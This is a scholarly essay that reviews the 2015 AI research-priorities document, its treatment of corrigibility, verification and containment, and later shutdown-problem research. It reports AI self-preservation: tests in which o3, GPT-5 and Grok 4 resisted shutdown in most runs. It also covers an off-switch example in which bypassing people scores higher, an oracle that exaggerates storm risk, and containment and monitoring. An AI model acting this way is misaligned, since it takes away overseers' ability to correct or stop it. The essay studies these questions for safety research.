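Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might solve the coin problem. They considered the neglected switch harder to fix, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They concluded that "a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem does not yet exist", and suggested that researchers might have to abandon utility maximization.

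"Corrigibility" also suggests that the shutdown utility function, $U_S$, may not be easy to write. If someone presses the button when an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once may endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

"Corrigibility" reported that Armstrong had a version of indifference that avoids the problem of the neglected switch, but still makes an agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong's "Motivated Value Selection" (2015) studied agents that are still acquiring their values and may try to manipulate the process. He found a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but added that nobody yet knew of general agents with the necessary features. This result is more hopeful than anything in "Corrigibility",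 and the priorities document doesn't cite it.

"Tractable" can also mean that researchers are able to make progress, and "Corrigibility" is decent evidence for that. In ten pages, it turns a vague worry into a small model, proves six theorems about it, and shows where its best idea fails. But the priorities document claims that practical work is tractable too, and "Corrigibility" contains no experiments or software. It also predicts that the eventual solution will look nothing like its framework.

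### What Hibbard's papers add

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, worked on the different problem of giving machines good goals and keeping those goals from being corrupted. None of the three cited works proposes a way to make a machine accept being switched off.

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, from 2012, describes a design with two agents. The first only observes the world and learns a model of it, including each person's values. Separate human-level systems, which Hibbard assumes are safe, do any acting needed in the meantime. He proved that the observing agent would report its model accurately and take no unintended actions. The second agent acts in the world, using a utility function that combines the values of everyone alive when it starts, as those values were at that time, so it gains nothing by making people easier to please. Hibbard argued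 that it wouldn't cause human extinction, since every sane person considers that close to the worst possible outcome, but he could not prove that it would avoid all unintended behaviour.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) comes closer to the subject of shutdown. He illustrates the incentive to avoid being turned off with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which attacks its crew after lip-reading their plan to disconnect it. But he acknowledges that his basic mathematical framework assumes an agent can't die, so it can't represent a shutdown.

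A later chapter of the book uses a more flexible framework, but its aim is to keep the agent's design intention unchanged as the agent grows. In one stage of training, the developers can even force damage and acts of self-protection on the agent so that it learns how these affect its future utility. For the purposes of correction, this is almost backwards, because people need an off switch most when the original design contains a mistake. (Hibbard did warn against building in self-protection directly, since the agent might then treat people as threats.)

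An agent with limited computing power can't work out in advance what it would decide if it had more, so it has trouble judging whether an upgrade is worthwhile. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) addresses this with an agent that models itself. The agent calculates how much value followed each of its past actions and learns to predict these values for new actions. Hibbard compares this to predicting how well a chess program will play with a deeper search.

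If the value comes from people's judgments, such an agent might increase it by changing the people. Hibbard's remedy is to compare two ratings of the same events, one by people as they were before the action and one by people as they are afterwards:

$$\delta = \text{rating by people afterwards} - \text{rating by people before}$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the action has made people easier to please, and the agent gets a value of 0 for it. For example, suppose the robot vacuum cleaner persuades the family that dust is good for children. Before this, they would have rated the week's cleaning at 4 out of 10, and now they rate it at 9. Here $\delta$ is 5, so the robot gets nothing for the persuasion. (Hibbard suggests three versions of the rule, which differ in how they treat ratings at several later times.)

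This rule might discourage some of the manipulation that worried Soares and colleagues. But a robot that cuts the wires of its off switch doesn't change anybody's standards, so $\delta$ is 0 and the rule doesn't apply. It would leave the wires alone only if the people's ratings already counted cutting them as bad enough. Hibbard also found it hard to imagine a proof that an agent would generalize correctly from past actions to new ones.

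The citation is accurate in a narrow sense, because Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mention Hibbard in connection with systems that avoid "undesirable behaviors" in general. But their sentence is about corrigible systems, so a reader would reasonably expect the references to be too.

### How tractable the problem turned out to be

By 2026, the claim that this work is tractable looked about half right. Researchers had proved more theorems and trained small agents to show no preference for running longer, but much of this progress was on a narrower problem. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation, the goal is an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of control as a system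 evolves, mostly the same conditions that were missing from the priorities document.

Russell's later position was more cautious than the document's. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a MIRI grant proposal with Russell as principal investigator, acknowledges that fully general corrigibility may be impossible even in principle.

Thornley considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably stop people from pressing it, and if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it will press the button itself. The proof needs six assumptions, most of which are standard requirements of consistent choice, such as not having circular preferences. The most disputable is that the agent cares only about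 the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

The theorem shows that an agent which meets its assumptions can't both prefer one of the two outcomes and leave the button alone, but it doesn't show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Utility indifference is meant to remove the preference by making the outcomes exactly equal in value, which requires a lot of recalculation.

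Thornley's alternative is an agent with gaps in its preferences. It compares two possible histories only if they have the same length, so it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. This differs from indifference, because adding a small bonus to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it, but not an agent that doesn't compare the options.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They measured neutrality with the formula

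$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\, \log_2 P(l)$$

where $P(l)$ is the chance that the game has length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. They also measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long the game lasts. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

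Thorstad objects that these agents would often perform badly. Suppose the short game contains 1 coin and the long one contains 100. A neutral agent plays each game half the time and averages 50.5 coins, although it could get 100 by always playing the long one. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects every coin in whichever game it plays. The objection seems right, and it also applies to ordinary work. A vacuum cleaner needs to prefer recharging to running out of power, and a neutral one might not if a dead battery counts as the end of its run. But the loss in performance could be worth accepting in a machine powerful enough to do serious harm.

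A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who had helped with the 2015 document, concerns an agent in a situation it never saw in training. The agent can shut down or move on to other new states. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have led to optimal behaviour in the situations the agent did see.

Some reward functions make shutting down the best choice. Swapping two rewards in such a function, the one for being off and the one for a state the agent can keep returning to, produces another function that fits the training equally well. Under the new function, shutting down is no longer the best choice, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. At most half of the possible reward functions therefore favour shutdown, and the share shrinks as the number of such states grows.

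Thorstad replies that training does affect behaviour in new situations. For example, somebody who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. The theorem is better evidence for the weaker claim that good behaviour in training does not by itself guarantee anything about shutdown in other situations.

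**Agents that are uncertain about their goals.** Russell helped develop an approach in which an agent is unsure what people want and can learn from an attempt to switch it off. For example, an agent might think there is a 0.1% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster scored at −1,000 points, and otherwise expect 10 points. The expected value of carrying on is then about 9 points. If an urgent request to stop raises the chance of disaster to 5%, the expected value falls to about −40, and the agent has a good reason to stop.

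Thorstad uses this kind of argument against Thornley's theorem. Its weakness is that it requires the robot to count the disaster as bad. A robot whose only goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible learns nothing relevant from the family's alarm. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point in 2015 with an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction. Such an agent might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

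Uncertainty may not be enough to make an agent accept shutdown, even if the agent and the person want exactly the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown if it and a rational person have different information. Suppose a family's robot has a plan that is worth 10 points in 40% of cases and −10 in the rest, and only the robot can tell which case it is in. If it lets the family decide, they always stop it, because the plan loses 2 points on average. If it goes ahead without asking in the good cases and stops itself in the bad ones, the average is 4 points. Bypassing the family is then better for everyone, provided that the points include everything the family cares about. The paper warns that the points may not include everything, and that some obvious ways of improving the situation can make it worse.

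*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty and gaps in preferences with a non-Archimedean utility function, in which some things matter so much that no amount of anything else can outweigh them. A robot might rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any number of clean rooms, so saving time would never justify blocking the instruction. The paper also requires the agent's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about everything else to be independent. This looks like a promising way to avoid assigning shutdown an exact value, but Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

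*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. Such an agent presses its off button if it can reach it. If it discovers how to escape human control, it uses that ability to shut itself down, which also warns its developers that it has become dangerous. The proposal deliberately gives up the condition that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown, and this invites the problem of the broken vase. *Shutdown-seeking AI* discusses this objection and treats it as less serious than Soares and colleagues did. That may be true when the button is easy to reach, but the agent has to do some useful work before pressing it, so its developers need to keep the button out of reach for a while.

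**Plain instructions.** Today's language models do not have a utility function that a designer could adjust in these ways. In tests that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by explaining more clearly how to comply. This is practical progress that the 2015 research priorities didn't anticipate, though the tests only measured whether a model let the shutdown happen, not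 whether it would repair a broken switch or build a successor without one.

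## Near-term verification and security against long-term control

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed shutdown among many research problems but did not say how much of the effort it deserved. They also did not rank their four headings or suggest a budget. Readers have to infer how they weighed ordinary software problems against machines that resist their owners by looking at how much they wrote about each, what they cited, and how they argued for the more speculative concern.

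### The counts

These counts are for the February 2016 preprint of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Word counts are rounded, and each numbered reference counts once per heading.

| Heading | Words, short term | Words, long term | References, short term | References, long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 490 | 320 | 12 | 4 |
| Validity | 390 | 580 | 2 | 19 |
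| Security | 250 | 250 | 6 | 2 |
| Control | 125 | 680 | 3 | 13 |

The balance is fairly even in words and references. Near-term verification and security together get about 740 words and 18 references, while long-term control gets 680 words and 13 references. Across the near-term and long-term halves combined, verification and control each get roughly 800 words and 16 references, but most of the verification material is near-term and most of the control material is long-term.

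Two block quotations make up a quarter of the long-term control passage. Without them it has about 510 words, fewer than long-term validity.

The January text of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* has the same pattern, with 15 references for near-term verification and 14 for long-term control. The two versions differ most in near-term validity, which had 7 references in January and 2 a year later. Of the other five, the authors cut three and kept two, a textbook and a book on machine ethics, without reference numbers.

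The number of references is a poor guide to how well established each field was. No author appears twice among the 12 works on near-term verification, but Hibbard, Bostrom and Soares wrote or co-wrote 7 of the 13 works on long-term control. Of the 35 different references in the whole long-term half, 6 are technical reports that MIRI issued in 2014. So the near-term citations come from a mature field with many independent groups, and the long-term ones from a handful of people who mostly knew each other's work.

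The counts also can't show which topics the authors wanted funded. A topic might get few words because it is easy to explain, or because the authors knew little about it. Near-term control has the shortest passage, even though engineers had studied human supervision of machines for decades.

### Proofs about software

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presents near-term verification partly as groundwork for long-term control. It predicts that proofs about low-level software and hardware will remove large classes of bugs from very capable systems too, and will become more valuable as those systems become more powerful.

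The main example of verification in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time among programs and stops them from interfering with each other. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof, with every step checked by computer, that seL4's code does what its formal specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took roughly 11 person-years, not counting work on general tools. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

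A kernel like seL4 is useful underneath almost any AI system. If the route planner in a robot vacuum cleaner crashes, the kernel can still pass the signal from the off switch to the motor. This works however capable the route planner is, so seL4 is a good example of near-term work with long-term uses.

But a kernel is small compared with a whole AI system. The authors hope that engineers can reach guarantees about the whole system by proving something about each component and then combining the results according to how the components are connected. Suppose the robot moves at 30 centimetres per second. Its sensor detects a stair at least 10 centimetres ahead, its software passes on the warning within 0.1 seconds, and its brakes stop it within 4 centimetres. The robot travels at most $30 \times 0.1 = 3$ centimetres before it brakes and 4 centimetres while braking, so it stops at least 3 centimetres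 from the edge. Different engineers can prove the three guarantees separately, and one of them can redesign the brakes without redoing the proof for the sensor.

This approach works best if the agent is built from separate modules, as in Russell and Norvig's textbook, where the modules are a predictive model, a utility function and a learning element. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that there is no formal "algebra" for defining and comparing more complicated designs. Today's language models fit the approach badly, because a single network does most of the predicting and choosing, and nobody can point to the part that contains its goals.

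### Components that learn

Each component also needs a guarantee of its own, which is difficult if the component learns. The authors mention "probably approximately correct" bounds from statistical learning theory. A bound of this kind guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that a learned rule makes mistakes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. In the simplest case, the rule comes from a finite set $H$ of possible rules and fits all $m$ training examples. The guarantee then holds if

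$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose the robot's stair detector is a neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. There are at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ such networks, so $\ln |H|$ is about 22 million. To be 99% sure that the detector is wrong at most once in a thousand times, the manufacturer needs about 22 billion examples. Collecting them at one per second would take about 700 years. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes sample sizes of this kind as "prohibitively large".

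The manufacturer could get the same guarantee with far fewer examples by testing the finished detector on about 4,600 new ones and finding no mistakes. A bigger obstacle than the number of examples is that both methods assume the examples are independent and come from the same range of situations the robot will meet. A guarantee based on carpeted stairs may be worthless on a glass staircase. The problem is harder for a very capable system, because its own actions could put it in situations that nobody sampled.

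*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests two partial ways around this. An engineer can prove that the robot acts correctly given the information it has, for example that it never drives towards a place it has identified as a stair. The proof doesn't require a model of the apartment, but the robot may still fail to identify the stair. Or a programmer can write part of the program by hand, such as a rule that the wheels never turn while the lid is open, and let the robot learn the rest. The handwritten part then holds whatever the robot learns.

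### The Gödel obstacle

Long-term verification has a difficulty with no near-term counterpart, which concerns systems that modify or improve themselves. Suppose a robot takes only actions that it can prove to be safe, using a formal system $T$ of axioms and rules. It considers replacing its program with a better one that also acts only on proofs in $T$. It can't check in advance everything the new program will do, because the new program will think of things the old one wouldn't. It would like to make a more general argument:

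1. The new program will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So whatever the new program does will be safe.

The robot has to prove step 2 inside $T$. Writing $\Box s$ for "$T$ proves $s$", it needs

$$\Box s \rightarrow s$$

for every statement $s$. Let $s$ be "$0 = 1$". Since $T$ can prove that $0 = 1$ is false, it could then prove that it never proves $0 = 1$, which amounts to proving its own consistency. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can do this. If the robot can make its argument, $T$ is therefore inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that driving down the stairs is safe.

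The robot could use a stronger system than its successor's system $T$, with an extra axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. But the successor, which has only $T$, would need a still weaker system for its own successor. A robot that starts five levels up can approve five upgrades and then has to stop improving.

Despite this obstacle, an engineer can still prove that a particular new program stops when somebody presses the switch, provided that the program is simple enough to analyse. The obstacle only prevents the robot from trusting a successor completely just because it uses the same methods of proof. People manage without this kind of certainty, and a machine that accepted high probabilities might too. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that lets a reasoner learn, in a limited sense, to trust its own future judgments.

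According to *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, it is unclear whether the problem can be overcome or whether it also affects other verification methods. The problem limits the argument that near-term work lays the groundwork for long-term control, because a better proof about a kernel doesn't help produce a proof about self-improvement.

### Attacks from outside and from within

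The two halves are more closely connected on security. The near-term passage deals with outside attackers, who have more to gain from breaking into AI systems as those systems take on more critical roles, and who can use machine learning to do it. One proposed remedy is to rule out whole kinds of flaws at a low level, in the hope of preventing bugs like Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let strangers read the memory of web servers. The paper also recommends using machine learning for defence, such as to detect intrusions, and studying how networked systems could decide which other systems to trust.

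"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether security will get easier or harder in the long term, but says that from a cryptographic perspective the conflict seems to favour defenders. This is true of encryption itself, since adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work and doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. But most attackers don't try every key. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, exposed secrets without anyone breaking the encryption. An attacker needs only one such bug, so a defender has to find them all. The claim about cryptography is therefore weak evidence about security in general.

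With a very capable system, threats can come from "within" the system as well as from outside attackers. As a fallback, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests a "container", an environment with limited access to everything else. Software that detects unusual behaviour or exploitable flaws could help to guard it. If containing an arbitrary system proves too hard, the paper suggests designing a system and its container together, so that each suits the other.

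Near-term work helps here because kernels like seL4 are designed to keep programs apart. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also cites HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build highly reliable software. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2016 that attackers in a HACMS test started with access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and failed to break into the rest. The same kind of defence applies to a misbehaving program that starts with the same access.

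Containment has a drawback that ordinary security doesn't. A machine that can't affect anything outside its container is safe but useless, so it has to produce some output, even if only text, and people have to judge that output. If a contained system designs a drug, for example, somebody has to read the design and decide whether to make it, and the container can't protect them if they fail to recognize that the design is harmful. Containment is still very valuable because it reduces the number of ways a machine can do damage.

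### The insurance argument

Near-term research is easy to justify because cars already crash and hackers already steal things. For long-term research, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that there is at least a "non-negligible" probability of systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and that this justifies a modest investment, just as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance.

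The paper supports the first claim with two famous mistakes. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1956 the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". The selection is a little one-sided, because both men underestimated what technology could do. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon was badly wrong in the other direction when he predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But the argument requires only uncertainty, and errors in both directions are a reason for it.

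Doubts about a particular method of building general intelligence don't refute the case for research on long-term control. The think tank Brookings cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Somebody who considers an event unlikely may still give it a 10% chance, and most people would insure a house against a risk that high.

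The comparison with insurance is less sound. An insurer pays for a new house after the old one burns down, whether or not the owner did anything to prevent the fire. Research pays nothing after a disaster. It is more like a smoke alarm, which is worth buying only if it works. Let

- $P$ be the chance that very capable systems arrive
- $D$ be the chance that they then cause a disaster, if nobody does the research
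- $L$ be the size of the loss
- $r$ be the fraction of the risk that the research removes
- $C$ be its cost.

The research is worthwhile if

$$P \times D \times L \times r > C$$

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses only $P$. As an invented example, suppose $P$ is 10%, $D$ is 5% and $L$ is \$100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. The expected loss is then $0.1 \times 0.05 \times \$100 \text{ trillion} = \$500$ billion. Research that costs \$10 million is worth doing if it removes more than 0.002% of the risk.

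The argument persuades many people because this bar is very low, but nobody knows $r$ to within a factor of a thousand. It is zero if the research produces nothing useful, in which case no value of $P$ can compensate, and negative if the research makes developers overconfident or helps them build dangerous systems sooner.

Suppose that spending the \$10 million on verifying car software instead would save ten lives, which governments might value at \$10 million each. To do better than this \$100 million benefit, the long-term research would have to remove more than 0.02% of the risk. This threshold is still small, but it is ten times the previous one, and I can't see how anyone in 2015 could have known whether a given project would exceed it.

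If researchers could do the same work better ten years later, with real systems to study, the only benefit of starting in 2015 is avoiding whatever would be lost by waiting. This is a serious objection to the corrigibility project, because Soares and colleagues expected the solution to look nothing like their framework. But someone has to train the later researchers, and a field that starts with nobody in it takes time to grow.

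The argument is good enough to justify *some* long-term research, which is all that "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" claims for it. It doesn't help much in choosing between another project on off switches and another on verified software.

### What the sceptical panel said

The long-term control passage ends with the intelligence explosion, about which it makes almost no argument. It quotes two other projects that had recommended studying the subject, and adds that any of the paper's long-term topics could contribute.

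The first quotation is from the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose task included addressing "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were broadly sceptical about an intelligence explosion but saw value in research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote both the scepticism and the support for this research.

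"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" shortens the quotation, though. An ellipsis replaces the rest of the sentence, in which the panel was also sceptical about a "coming singularity" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The omitted words concern the subject of the heading. In their next paragraph, which the paper doesn't quote, Horvitz and Selman report that the group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

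The quotation still reasonably supports the narrow claim that the panel thought more research would be valuable. But the panel mainly had verification research in mind, and some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". A reader who sees the quotation under long-term control could easily overestimate how worried the panel was.

The second quotation comes from Horvitz's *Reflections and Framing* (2014), the plan for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, a programme of regular reports on AI. The plan listed loss of control as one of 18 topics. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* begins the quotation just after the words "Some have speculated that", which matters little because the paper introduces the passage as a concern about a possibility. The paper also leaves out a question about how to make such outcomes less likely, which would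 have helped its case.

Horvitz wrote that the research might reduce people's anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible, a reason even a confident sceptic could accept. He also expected delays in using valuable AI, for example in hospitals, to continue to matter more than the concerns some people had voiced. Although he thought the danger was remote, he too made the groundwork argument. Under a separate topic, safety and autonomy, he wrote that progress in theorem proving and program verification would have implications for loss of control.

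Horvitz later wrote *Rise of Concerns About AI* with Tom Dietterich, another member of the panel. They pointed out that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms for learning and reasoning, though they allowed for large jumps in ability.

Stanford's reports expressed more concern over time. GeekWire summarized the first, from 2016, as advice to put away nightmares of a robot uprising for at least 15 years. The next panel wrote in AI100's *What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) that losing meaningful control becomes more concerning as systems grow more capable and society depends on them more, but it focused more on present dangers. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) called both short-term and long-term impacts "of critical importance".

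### Is "near-term and long-term" the right division?

By then several researchers had criticized the division itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used the two terms inconsistently. According to the summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, "near-term" usually refers to well-understood issues related to recent machine learning, while "long-term" can refer to much more advanced systems or to lasting effects on things like international security or race relations.

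Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the distinction between near-term and long-term concerns with four separate questions. They asked whether a concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones, whether its effects are soon or far off, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be.

The 2015 labels work well for near-term and long-term control, which differ in all four respects. They work less well elsewhere in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The short-term half includes "accidental" wars started by autonomous weapons, which might come soon and also be uncertain and extreme. The Gödel obstacle concerns very advanced systems, but it is a mathematical problem that somebody could solve next year.

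Topics can also move from long-term to near-term research. In 2015, resistance to shutdown was an idea about systems far in the future, but researchers now test for it in publicly available language models. The extreme outcomes remain uncertain.

The practical worry behind the debate is that focusing on either near-term or long-term problems takes attention from the other. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about research budgets, because money spent on one area can't be spent on the other.

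### Guaranteed safe AI

Russell and Tegmark have since returned to verification with a more ambitious plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including both of them and Omohundro, whose argument about self-preservation they had cited in 2015. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
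- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

This approach turns each part of the 2015 verification theorem into a research programme. The world model contains the assumptions $\varphi$, and the specification contains the requirements $\psi$. The guarantee can also be a probability. For example, it might be that a robot vacuum cleaner has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of falling down the stairs, if the model of the apartment is right.

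The plan handles learning systems cleverly by having a neural network produce a proof along with its work, so nobody has to prove anything about the inside of the network. For example, the network could write a control program for the robot and a proof that the program is safe. Finding the proof may take a very capable machine, but a short, simple program can check it, so people don't have to trust the machine that found it. This is the most plausible part of the plan because language models have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2015.

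The world model is the least plausible part. Andrew Dickson made the main criticism in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers can model a kernel almost perfectly and a bridge well enough, but they can't model a human body closely enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or a society closely enough to prove that a message won't cause a riot. Even a proof about a machine's hardware doesn't show that nobody has tampered with that machine, so someone has to keep inspecting it.

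Supporters can answer that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything. An AI system that runs part of an electricity grid needs a model of the grid, which engineers already have, and a safe fallback for when the grid stops behaving as the model predicts. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, led by Dalrymple. This answer seems right for power stations and chip design, but it doesn't work for the general-purpose assistants that most people now use, because nobody can write down all the effects an assistant might have.

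Proofs about neural networks themselves remain modest. Most published results concern local robustness. For a given picture $x$, the researcher proves that a network $f$ gives the same label to every picture $x'$ that differs from it by no more than a small amount $\rho$:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \rho \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

This guarantee covers only pictures very close to $x$, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved how accurate some very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, were at picking the largest of a few numbers. They found that a better understanding of how a network works allowed shorter proofs. As far as published work shows, nobody had a comparable proof about the behaviour of a leading language model by early October 2026.

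Tegmark and Omohundro have nonetheless made the strongest claim for verification. Their 2023 paper on the subject is subtitled *The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (AGI is a machine about as capable as people at most mental work). In 2015 Tegmark had helped list verification and control as separate problems, each with its own research. If the later claim is right, work on control that doesn't end in a proof can't succeed against a sufficiently capable machine. Dickson's objection is especially strong here, because a proof that people will stay in control needs a world model that includes the people.

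## From list to projects: the companion survey and the 2015 grants

The priorities document gives most topics a sentence or two, which isn't much help to someone writing a research proposal. The Future of Life Institute therefore compiled the companion survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which has 27 pages of possible projects. In the introduction, the institute hopes that "potential grantees" will still apply even if the survey omits their topic. The institute was about to award several million dollars in grants, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk.

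The survey repeats most of the January priorities document and adds new material after many passages. Some of the additions came from MIRI's technical agenda and a workshop about it, and some from lists that Tegmark, Mallah, Kramar and others drew up. The survey also adds a colloquial question for security, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", which the January document lacked.

The companion survey repeats the two paragraphs on short-term control and adds no numbered questions after them, so a researcher interested in drivers or weapons officers had only the original suggestions about handovers and dividing work between people and computers.

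Short-term verification, by contrast, gained a list of dangerous kinds of software bugs, including some that disappear when a programmer looks for them. The contributors were probably more interested in very capable AI than in cars, and people who studied drivers already had their own literature.

### Corrigibility and Domesticity

The survey splits long-term control into two subsections. The first, "Corrigibility and Domesticity", repeats the priorities document's passages on shutdown, resources and the intelligence explosion, so its main question about correction is still how to design a system that has no reason to avoid shutdown.

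Two numbered questions follow: whether high uncertainty, together with an agent's "respect for the unknown", could be an effective safety mechanism, and whether steep discounting of the future could control the incentives of an "untrusted general AI". Either mechanism could weaken an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, though neither question mentions an off switch.

The subsection's closing argument about method cites a claim that the control problem changes in kind when AI becomes more capable than people. Suppose a manufacturer tests a thousand robot vacuum cleaners that don't understand what their off switches do, and all of them stop when someone presses the switch. This is good evidence about those robots but very weak evidence about a later model that understands the switch, because none of the thousand could have planned to resist. The survey concludes that researchers need convincing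 deductive arguments before it makes sense to test a solution by experiment.

This conclusion seems too strong, because a test that a weak robot fails is useful immediately, even though the manufacturer can't rely on a test that it passes. The same subsection also includes a recommendation, taken from the priorities document, for experiments on simple systems that acquire resources.

### Safe and Unsafe Agent Architectures

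The second subsection, "Safe and Unsafe Agent Architectures", is almost entirely new. It starts by noting that predicting exactly what a complex program will do generally takes at least as much computation as running it. Safety researchers therefore have to aim for something more modest, such as a guarantee that some measure of the program's behaviour stays within bounds.

One suggestion is to avoid building an agent at all. An "Oracle AI" would only answer questions, and a "Virtual AI" would act only in an abstract world, with no way of finding out that another world exists. According to the survey, nobody has substantiated the common assumption that both are safe. An oracle that improves itself may develop a goal of acquiring knowledge. For example, an oracle that could forecast the weather better with more weather stations might exaggerate the risk of storms so that its users build more.

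Several questions concern systems that rewrite themselves. Let $F$ be the rule by which a system turns its current program $p$ into the next one. The system then runs through the programs

$$p,\; F(p),\; F(F(p)),\; \ldots$$

The program stops changing if it reaches a fixed point, a program for which $F(p) = p$. It could also enter a limit cycle, in which the same few programs recur. A fixed point is a stable attractor if programs that start out slightly different from it also end up there. The survey's questions include whether systems that don't optimize anything turn into optimizers, how quickly this happens, how strongly optimizers attract other designs, and whether oracles are also attractors.

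These questions matter for shutdown because the instrumental argument applies to optimizers. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows fixed rules has no reason to protect its off switch. But if it may replace any rule with one that leaves the floor cleaner, it could eventually become a program that does whatever leaves the floor cleanest, which would give it a reason to protect the switch. Building a non-agent would then protect people only temporarily.

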